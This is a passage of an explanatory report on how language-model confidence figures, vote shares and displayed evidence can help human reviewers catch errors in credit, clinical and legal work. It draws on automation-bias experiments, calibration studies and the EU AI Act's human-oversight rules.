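| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

An average error of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice, and most participants did not notice the error. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so asking reviewers to decide first does not remove the figure's influence.

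Recalibration barely affects which answers reach the reviewer, but it can change what she does with them, which gives a firm a reason to recalibrate. A raw figure of 95% on answers that are right 70% of the time overstates their accuracy by much more than the figures Li and colleagues tested.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and gave them feedback on accuracy during practice. About three quarters of the participants now recognized the mismatch. Those with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their overall results did not improve. Correcting the figure before displaying it is therefore safer than showing the raw figure with a disclaimer. The task was easy to understand and had no real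 consequences, so a test with a firm's own reviewers could give different results.

Because the figure influences the reviewer, her catch rate may also vary within the review pile. Suppose 59 of the 79 errors have a displayed confidence below 50% and she catches 70% of them, while the other 20 have a higher figure and she catches 30%. She still catches 60% overall. But if the firm raises its threshold and sends her another 200 answers containing ten errors, those answers will have the highest figures in the pile. At a 30% catch rate, she would find three of the ten errors, rather than the six expected from her average.

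### Professionals given wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Professional experience reduces it but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

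| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The test involved no AI, and the suggestions were ratings of images rather than text from a language model. It still resembles a review pile in one respect, the error rate, which was 30% for the later suggestions and 26% in the example. A firm that assumes its senior staff catch 60% of errors may be too optimistic.

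Training in the use of AI does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got some suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

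The same team then tested whether a displayed figure could help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group.

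That is the most direct evidence that a figure can improve a professional's review of a language model's answer. However, the rating was an average from three models of different families, so the trial did not test ChatGPT's confidence in its own answers. Inserted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than a model's own errors, some of which other models share. The physicians saw the benchmark accuracy and the case rating together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

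### What to show the reviewer

Take the loan agreement again, in which a credit officer wants to know how long a borrower has to pay a missed instalment. The software could show her the model's answer in at least four ways:

| Display | What the credit officer sees |
|---|---|
| No figure | 10 days |
| Corrected figure | 10 days, 83% likely to be right |
| Rival answers with vote shares | 10 days in 7 of 10 runs, 30 days in 2, 5 days in 1 |
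| Evidence for each answer | The clause that supports 10 days, beside the amendment that supports 30 |

Without a confidence figure, a reviewer has only the answer and any explanation given with it. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that if she can't check the answer, she will judge whether it is right only a little better than chance. A corrected figure gives her more information. Researchers have tested such figures on people, though Li and colleagues used photographs and Qazi and colleagues used ratings from other models. A reviewer who sees a corrected figure of 83% knows that about one in six such answers is wrong, but not which part of the answer to check.

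Rival answers give the reviewer something to check, since she can look for why two runs gave 30 days. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of advice for physicians in radiology, including a list of possible diagnoses. Such a list resembles rival answers, but showing reviewers the vote shares from repeated runs appears to be only a proposal so far. One risk is that she may mistake "7 of 10 runs" for a 70% chance that the answer is right. Another is that when a model repeats the same error in every run, she will see "10 of 10" and no rival answer.

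Showing the reviewer the evidence for each answer lets her settle the question by reading two passages. This format is mostly a proposal, and experiments with related formats give mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also finds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. These findings favour showing passages copied from the source document over the model's own argument, because a passage makes the answer easier to check, while an argument mainly makes it more persuasive.

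But people may not read the evidence. In the study by Kim and colleagues, each AI answer came with links to its sources. Participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading those sources, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. A firm can record whether reviewers open the passages instead of asking them whether they did.

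Until a firm has tested these displays, it can use the figure for sorting and have the reviewer record her own answer before showing her the model's answer and any figure. The figure may still sway her, but the firm can count how often she changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### What sign-off requires

A reviewer cannot tell from a figure of 97% whether the answer she is signing off is one of the three in a hundred that are wrong. To find out, she needs the loan agreement, the patient's record or the statute, and enough knowledge to use it. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show how people perform without these. Participants who answered questions with GPT-3.5's help were right 51% of the time, against 52% for the model alone. When participants overruled either of the two models tested, they were right 33% of the time, while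 the models had been right on 39% of those questions. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped people recognize doubtful answers, but did not make their own answers more accurate, because they could not work out the right ones.

The reviewer also needs enough time to check each answer. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 300 answers take 50 hours. A firm that allows only 20 hours is giving reviewers four minutes per answer. It should measure how many errors they catch in that time, because the catch rate from a pilot with unlimited time does not apply.

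A reviewer has authority to reject an answer if she can do so without a manager's approval and without missing a target for cases closed. The firm can check its records to see whether reviewers use that authority. In the example, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects nothing would reject about 47 of the 300 answers. If she rejects only three, either the model has improved a great deal or she is approving answers without checking them.

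Sign-off also depends on random checks of the high-confidence answers the firm released, and these checks are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. A 5% check of the 700 covers 35 answers, and even if the error rate doubled to 6%, a sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in nine.

These random checks must also be more thorough than the daily review. If the checkers catch only 60% of errors, a true error rate of 3% will look like 1.8%. Two people could independently answer each question from the source documents, without seeing the model's answer or the figure, and then compare results.

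A firm can measure the catch rate by mixing answers it knows are wrong into the review pile and removing them before use. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate is 50% to 69%. In the example, that implies about 45 to 60 wrong answers in use, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The best planted errors are therefore real mistakes that the firm found earlier.

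For each decision, the firm should record the question, all the sampled answers, the model version, the confidence figure and whether the reviewer saw it, the documents she opened, and her own answer, decision and reasons. The firm can then calculate how often reviewers catch wrong answers at each level of confidence. If an error causes harm, it can also find out whether the reviewer lacked the evidence or overlooked it.

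### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require much of this for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the Act's rules on human oversight, as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. They can build these measures into the system or specify them for the *deployer*, the organization that uses it.

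The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

A confidence figure falls under the third item, since a reviewer who takes a raw 95% at face value is not interpreting the output correctly. The fourth covers the authority to reject an answer. The article does not require a provider to display confidence or set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. It requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, so it does not require a second reviewer for a credit decision.

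Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the Act. The Act calls for awareness of the bias, but awareness may not change the outcome. The physicians in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of training in AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Testers can use a checklist to confirm that a firm warned its reviewers about automation bias, and can plant errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

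None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Both dates are later than the original ones. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Annex III includes assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and the administration of justice, while Annex I covers medical devices. It does not list contract review by a private law firm.

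The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further delay. A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a credit model in 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years, but its reviewers would be just as prone to automation bias.

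## Clinical use

The medical study closest to the full procedure is *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), by radiologists at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases, sampled 20 answers to each, and asked for a confidence figure with every answer. This let them compare stated confidence, agreement among the answers, and a combination of the two on the same cases.

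The cases came from an online quiz run by the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each model saw the images, the patient's age and sex, and the main complaint or medical history, and chose among the listed diagnoses. Most quiz takers are radiologists or trainees. On the median case, 59% of them had answered correctly.

### The Top Weighted Score

Han and colleagues combined agreement and stated confidence in one score for each diagnosis:

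> score = (runs that gave the diagnosis × their average stated confidence) / all runs

In their example, 12 of 20 runs give diagnosis A with an average confidence of 80%, and the other 8 give B with an average of 90%. A scores 12 × 80 / 20 = 48, and B scores 8 × 90 / 20 = 36. A wins, and its 48 is the Top Weighted Score for the case.

The Top Weighted Score selects the same answer as a vote by summed confidence. The score is agreement multiplied by average confidence, here 60% × 80%, so it can't exceed either. This helps with overconfident models. For GPT-5, the calibration error was 0.206 with agreement, 0.172 with average stated confidence and 0.098 with the Top Weighted Score. But the formula is fixed and doesn't adjust for how often the model has been right. If a model's answers with 90% agreement and 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, their score would still be 81%.

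The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC:

| Model | First stated figure | Average stated figure | Agreement | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The Top Weighted Score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but its lead over plain agreement was between 0.008 and 0.052. For Gemini, the 95% interval ran from 0.731 to 0.920 for the score and from 0.682 to 0.897 for agreement. This overlap doesn't prove that the two signals are equally good, since both come from the same cases, but Han and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. Gemini's majority vote got 26 cases wrong, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking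 to the top could change AUROC by about 0.04, as much as the score's lead. Han and colleagues also devised the score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

For Claude, the confidence stated in the first run had the highest AUROC. The comparison isn't exact, because that confidence refers to the first answer while the other measures refer to the answer that won a vote. First-run confidence also did well for GPT-5 but was close to useless for Gemini, the most accurate model. Han and colleagues suspect that chance in a single draw explains much of this pattern. A hospital that asks only once won't know whether the stated confidence is useful until it tests its own model.

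### What voting added

A majority vote over 20 runs raised Claude's score from 46 to 52 correct cases out of 94, and the change across different numbers of runs was statistically significant (P = 0.01). GPT-5 went from 63 to 64 and GPT-4o from 41 to 44, while Gemini fell from 70 to 68. The researchers suggest that Gemini tended to repeat the same errors in every run, so a vote could correct few of them.

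Han and colleagues report the accuracy of first answers and majority votes, but not of the answers with the highest weighted score. Their results therefore provide some evidence about sorting cases for review, but none about whether weighting picks better diagnoses. Weighting could rarely have changed the choice anyway, because the runs mostly agreed.

A later notice, *Correction* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), removes a table footnote, corrects the entropy formula and completes one rounded percentage, but changes none of the results.

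Twenty runs of GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes of processing and about 128,000 tokens per case, compared with two minutes and 87,000 tokens for GPT-4o. A hospital could shorten the wait by sending the requests at the same time, but it would still pay for all of them. The researchers judged that ten runs were enough to stabilize the results.

Stated confidence did worse in studies of earlier models. Han and colleagues cite a radiology study by Huppertz and others in which accuracy stayed below 50% even at the highest stated confidence. In 2025 Omar and others reported that weaker models tended to state higher confidence on clinical questions, and Bentegeac and others found that token probabilities predicted correct answers to medical exam questions better than stated confidence did. The models in those two studies are now well behind the best available, so their figures are a poor basis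 for a purchase in 2026.

### Probabilities for listed diagnoses

Decision models, which return a probability for each listed answer and write no text, have had their first tests in medicine. In October 2026 Madrid-García and colleagues compared several of them with GPT-6 Sol, which wrote its probabilities as text, on rheumatology cases and exam questions. They used 172 questions from Spain's specialty-training exams, in Spanish and English, and 70 case vignettes, most of them published reports of rare diseases or conditions that resemble them. Each vignette came with a list of 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52 of the 70 vignettes.

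Suppose a hospital released every answer with a probability of at least 0.90. The table shows what it would have released and how much of that was right, using the English exam questions and the 52 vignettes:

| Model | Exam answers released | Right | Vignette answers released | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 170 of 172 | 100% | 23 of 52 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 127 of 172 | 100% | 22 of 52 | 95.5% |
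| Jev | 132 of 172 | 98.5% | 13 of 52 | 84.6% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 138 of 172 | 95.7% | 15 of 52 | 73.3% |

In Spanish, Jev's released answers were again 98.5% right, Luna's 99.3% and Sol's 100%, but Microsoft-Decision-1's only 91.3%.

The threshold that worked for Jev on exam questions did not work on vignettes from the same specialty. Jev's accuracy fell from 92% on the exam questions to 50% on the vignettes, but its average probability fell only from 92% to 66%. The vignette figures are imprecise. Jev's 84.6% is 11 of 13 answers, with a 95% interval from 58% to 96%, and even Sol's 23 correct answers out of 23 are compatible with an error rate of about 14%.

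The exam results may slightly understate the models' accuracy. Jev gave two wrong English answers a probability of at least 0.90. One was to a 2011–2012 question about preventing hip fractures, the only exam question that Sol got wrong. Jev, Luna and Sol all chose bisphosphonates, a class of bone-strengthening drugs, but the official answer is physical activity. Madrid-García and colleagues note that the official answer may no longer reflect current practice.

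### When the right diagnosis is not on the list

In the remaining 18 of the 70 vignettes, every candidate was wrong. The lists came from diagnoses that language models had proposed in an earlier study, so none of those models had named the right disease in these cases. The same thing can happen when a hospital has one model generate candidates and another choose among them.

Jev, Luna and Sol each gave one of these wrong answers a probability of at least 0.90. A wrong diagnosis can score highly just because the others on the list fit even worse. Counting these wrong answers as errors lowers the share of released answers that were right from 84.6% to 78.6% for Jev, from 95.5% to 91.3% for Luna and from 100% to 95.8% for Sol.

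Adding "None of the above" to each list helped very little. Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases, and never when the right diagnosis was listed. Jev and Sol never chose it in those 18 cases. A hospital should therefore test whether its model uses a fallback option before relying on one to catch missing diagnoses.

Repeating the request adds nothing for some of these models. Luna returned the same answers with the same probabilities in all three runs, so sampling it ten times would give the same answer ten times. Sol gave the same exam answers every time but changed its answer in 6 of the 52 vignettes. Such changes could be a useful warning, but the study did not check whether the changed answers were more often wrong.

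### How many errors land in the review pile

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports a larger test that shows how much a review threshold can help. Jev and GPT-6 Sol answered three sets of questions. MetaMedQA has 1,373 exam questions, some deliberately unanswerable. PubMedQA has 500 questions to answer from the abstract of a research paper, and DiagnosisArena has 915 difficult published cases.

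Suppose a clinician reviews every answer with a probability below 0.90. From the study's results one can work out how many of the errors she would see:

| Test and model | Answers she reviews | Share of all errors among them | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA, Jev | 47% | 86% | 6.6% |
| MetaMedQA, Sol | 7% | 24% | 14.1% |
| PubMedQA, Jev | 23% | 56% | 12.2% |
| PubMedQA, Sol | 26% | 52% | 14.0% |
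| DiagnosisArena, Jev | 83% | 90% | 24.1% |
| DiagnosisArena, Sol | 29% | 64% | 8.9% |

A reviewer who read 29% of the answers, chosen at random, would see about 29% of the errors. On the difficult cases, using Sol's reported confidence to choose the same number of answers would more than double the share of errors she saw. Jev's reported confidence barely helped on those cases. She would have to read 83% of the answers to see 90% of the errors, and about a quarter of the answers she skipped would be wrong.

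On MetaMedQA, the comparison between Jev and Sol depends on the threshold. Jev looks much safer at 0.90, since Sol gave 93% of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, including 180 of its 237 wrong ones. With a stricter threshold that released about half of Sol's answers, 94.2% of them were right, compared with 93.9% for Jev at a similar coverage. Jev was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146, but Sol was more accurate overall, which made up for its inflated probabilities once the threshold was set to suit them.

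A single human annotator agrees with the official PubMedQA answers only 78% of the time, about as often as either model, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of an unclear abstract. Both models were also poor at recognizing inconclusive evidence. When the official answer was "maybe", Jev chose it 27% of the time and Sol 25%.

The models showed a similar weakness on the 162 MetaMedQA questions for which the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev chose it for 10.5% of them and Sol for 8.6%. On 100 questions about an organ that does not exist, Jev picked a specific medical answer 52 times. The prompt did not warn the models that some questions had no answer. In an earlier study that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate of correct responses to unanswerable questions from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%. They did not check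 whether Jev's probabilities were lower on the unanswerable questions.

Real referral letters often lack a test result or a drug history, so a hospital will face questions that a letter doesn't contain enough information to answer. The hospital could first ask the model whether the letter contains the information needed, and send the case to a clinician if the answer is no. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also suggest this, but nobody has yet shown that models answer that first question reliably.

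### Does a calibration error of 0.10 mean one confident error in ten?

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) measured calibration by specialty in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. In a second call, they showed each model its own answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
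|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, but its calibration error was 50% larger. The average error across the six models ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for questions on social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

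The threefold range in calibration error between specialties is hard to interpret. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance, so the dermatology result may be close to the best possible. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and preventive medicine also had the lowest accuracy. Their prompt may have added noise, because it asked the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain. The result is still a good reason for a hospital to test each specialty separately, but it does not justify assuming that dermatology is safe.

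Boie and colleagues go on to claim that a calibration error of 0.10 means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten. That does not follow, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can be in either direction and at any level of confidence. Three invented models all have an error of 0.10:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 100% | None |
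| 60% for every answer | 50% | None, though half the answers are wrong |
| 99% for every answer | 89% | 11 in 100 |

The claim holds for an overconfident model that nearly always states high confidence, like the third model. Such a model has an error rate of at least 10% and states high confidence in nearly all of its wrong answers.

Results from the two studies of decision models show how loose the connection is. Here a confident error is a wrong answer with a probability of at least 0.90:

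| Model and test | Calibration error | Confident errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, rheumatology exam in English | 0.062 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, DiagnosisArena | 0.084 | 6.3% |
| Jev, DiagnosisArena | 0.105 | 4.2% |
| Jev, PubMedQA | 0.141 | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol, MetaMedQA | 0.146 | 13.1% |

On difficult cases, Jev had a calibration error of 0.105, and only about one in 24 of its answers was wrong with high reported confidence, partly because it seldom reported high confidence. Luna's reported confidence on the exam was too low, so its calibration error came from giving correct answers too little confidence. A hospital that wants to know how often a model is confidently wrong should count those answers directly, which takes the same labelled sample as measuring calibration error.

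### Radiology's Last Exam

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam) tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a radiologist when they should. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed it and tested 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

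A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing over cases it could not solve. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases.

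*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy of 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists on the lab's earlier version of the test. Accuracy has therefore been the easier part for the models to improve, though the two versions of the test differ, so comparing their scores directly would be misleading.

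The scoring rule makes the RadLE total hard to apply in a hospital. Because the reward and the penalty are equal, a fully confident answer gains points on average whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If lower confidence shrinks the reward and the penalty equally, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns the most points on average when the model reports full confidence. Under the Brier score, the best report would be 60%. A good RadLE total therefore shows that a model's confident answers are mostly right, but a hospital that releases findings needs them to be almost always right.

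### Which tasks could use the figure

The evidence gives some support for using confidence to decide which answers a clinician reads first, whether she will read them all or currently has time for only some. On difficult cases, Sol's probabilities singled out 29% of the answers, which contained 64% of the errors. Agreement and the Top Weighted Score also ranked Gemini's ultrasound diagnoses fairly well. Confidence would have been a poor guide for GPT-4o on the same images or for Jev on difficult cases.

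The most suitable tasks have a short list of possible answers, use text that contains what the model needs, and leave time for a check. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho suggest screening articles for systematic reviews and checking whether patients meet the criteria for a trial. An error in either can matter, but a clinician can usually find it before it affects treatment. Their results come from exam questions, abstracts and published cases, so a hospital would have to test the method on its own screening decisions. If it recalibrates the confidence figures, it should use each patient's records for either fitting or testing, but not both, as *MedJev* (2026) does when evaluating option probabilities. Otherwise the test would partly measure how well the correction works on patients whose records were used to fit it.

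The order in which clinicians review a model's answers should depend on urgency as well as confidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a scan shows no bleeding in the brain and 60% sure of the cause of a mild rash. If clinicians reviewed the least confident answer first, they would start with the rash. But if a missed bleed costs $100,000 in harm and a wrong answer about the rash costs $500, the expected costs of error are $5,000 and $200, so they should start with the scan. A hospital can estimate these costs only roughly, but sorting cases into even three urgency levels would prevent the worst mistakes.

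None of these studies supports releasing clinical answers without review. The strongest result is that all 170 of Sol's exam answers with confidence above 0.90 were correct, but by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. On the rheumatology vignettes, which are closer to practice, Sol had only 23 answers above the threshold. If a review costs $50, a released error costs $50,000 and the reviewer catches every error, then by the threshold formula an answer needs a 99.9% chance of being right to be released without review. To support that figure, a hospital would need about 3,000 released answers from its own patients, all of them correct.

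The studies also did not follow patients or test the models with a clinician reviewing their answers. Experiments with physicians who received wrong advice suggest that a reviewer will miss some of the errors among answers flagged for low confidence, so the share of errors flagged is an upper limit on the share she would catch.

### The basis of the advice

Under US law, whether decision-support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decisions about a patient and let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely mainly on them. Software intended to analyse medical images does not qualify. The FDA's guidance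 on clinical decision support software explains how the agency applies these conditions.

A product that read ultrasound images as Han's models did would therefore fall outside the exemption, even if its confidence figures were reliable. Software that reads a referral letter and suggests a diagnosis could qualify, but a confidence figure would not meet the condition that the clinician can review the basis for the suggestion. To check "giant cell arteritis, 93%", a clinician needs the symptoms and blood results that led to the suggestion and the criteria that connect them to the disease.

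A decision model's diagnosis is especially hard for a clinician to check because the model gives no reasons. A developer could have the software show the relevant passages of the letter beside the probability, or break the diagnosis into smaller questions that the clinician can check one at a time, such as whether the patient is over 50 and whether she has a new headache. With sampled answers, seven runs may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, so the software has to show the clinician the findings in the patient's record that support the diagnosis and any that count against it.

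If the software released an answer with no clinician involved, nobody would review the basis for the answer. A developer planning that use would have to treat the product as a medical device and show that it is safe and effective for it.

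## Legal use

How much a model's reported confidence adds in legal work depends on the task, because some answers are easier to check than others. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes. When software sorts thousands of documents for a lawsuit, an expert can read a random sample and estimate how many it got wrong. A prediction of how a court will decide a pending dispute can't be checked until the court rules.

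### Finding authorities

Early chat models were unreliable at finding authorities, the cases and statutes that lawyers cite to support a point of law. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time often gave plausible answers to legal questions that rested on false premises, and could not always predict when they would make up law.

Newer models still tend to cite something when nothing fits. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* using CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. For each excerpt, the model must pick the holding of a cited case (what the court decided) from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

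The table shows the results for three decision models and three chat models:

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Pplx-decider and Gemini both scored 88% on the ordinary five-option questions, so a firm comparing only those scores would not have learned that one of them cites a wrong holding much more often when the right one is missing. The chat models ran with little or no reasoning and might do better with stronger settings. Demir did not ask them for confidence figures in the main test, so these results don't show whether a firm could have used such figures to spot the wrong picks.

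Comparing two models' answers is a useful filter for research, but it doesn't catch every error. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. However, the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Changes in the law also cause confident errors. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer systems 60 questions on Indian contract law and asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10. Average scores ranged from 8.8 to 9.4.

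| System | Wrong answers out of 60 | Wrong with a score of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

A firm that reviewed only answers scored below 9 would have released all of Meta AI's errors and more than half of the other systems' errors. All three systems did worst on ten questions about recent law, mainly a 2018 amendment on when courts must enforce a contract. ChatGPT got 70% of these right, compared with 92% of the rest. Perplexity invented a seven-day period for one notice requirement. The statute sets 30 days, so anyone who opened it would have found the error. The sample is small, and asking each system to answer as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict may have raised the scores.

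### Seven runs that cite the same case

Suppose a lawyer asks a model ten times whether a lender that has accepted late payments for a year must give notice before it calls a default. All ten answers are yes. Seven cite the same case, with an average confidence of 94%, and the other three each cite a different case with 80% confidence. The shared case gets seven votes to one for each of the other cases, or 6.58 to 0.80 when votes are weighted by confidence. Plain voting, weighted voting and picking the most confident answer all select the shared case.

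The result is compatible with at least four situations:

- The case does not exist.
- It exists but decides something else.
- It supports the point, but a later court overruled it or it comes from the wrong jurisdiction.
- It supports the point and is still good law.

A model can give the same citation in seven sampled answers and still be wrong, because the same error can recur in every sample. It can also easily imitate the fixed format of a citation, so an invented case can look real. A lawyer can search a legal database to see whether the case exists, read it to see whether it supports the point, and use a citator (an index of later decisions that mention a case) to see whether it is still good law.

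Checking that a cited authority exists is not enough to verify a citation. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court matters involving false AI output, and Demir counts 2,203 entries in it by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

Once the lawyer has read the case, she no longer needs the vote or the confidence figure. She can cite a case that is directly on point even if the model's confidence was 40%, and seven votes won't help her in court if the case doesn't exist.

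Even if the model's confidence is well calibrated, a lawyer has to read everything she cites. Suppose a firm has shown that citations with seven votes and reported confidence above 90% are sound 97% of the time. If errors are independent, a brief with 60 such citations has an 84% chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.97⁶⁰). Even at 99.9%, the chance is about 6%. The lawyer can use the confidence figure to decide which citations to read first when she is short of time, and the three rival cases are worth looking up as leads.

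### Predicting or arguing an outcome

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to a hard legal question each time they are asked. They used 500 split decisions from US federal appeals courts. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in five paragraphs, changed the names and presented both sides' best arguments with equal strength. The researchers then asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, at temperature zero.

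| Model | Questions on which the answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested o1, whose temperature users could not lower, on 50 of the questions, and its answer changed on 14.

If the model favours one party in 70% of its runs, a majority vote over five runs will still go to the other party about 16% of the time, and a vote over 21 runs about 3% of the time. More runs make the result more repeatable, but there is little reason to think they make it more accurate, since single answers agreed with the court about as often as a coin toss would.

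Full agreement among the samples was no better a sign that an answer was correct. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions. Its overall agreement with the court implies that these unanimous answers matched the court's decision at most 59% of the time. The majority's decision is also a debatable standard of correctness, because at least one judge on each panel disagreed with it.

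A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. A lawyer preparing a case could use the answers that favour her opponent to see which arguments she has to rebut, but a vote among the sampled answers would discard them.

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may change their answers less. *Prompting from the bench*, a 2025 paper on legal interpretation, describes research in which GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers when the prompt changed, but its judgments about the ordinary meaning of words still matched people's judgments poorly.

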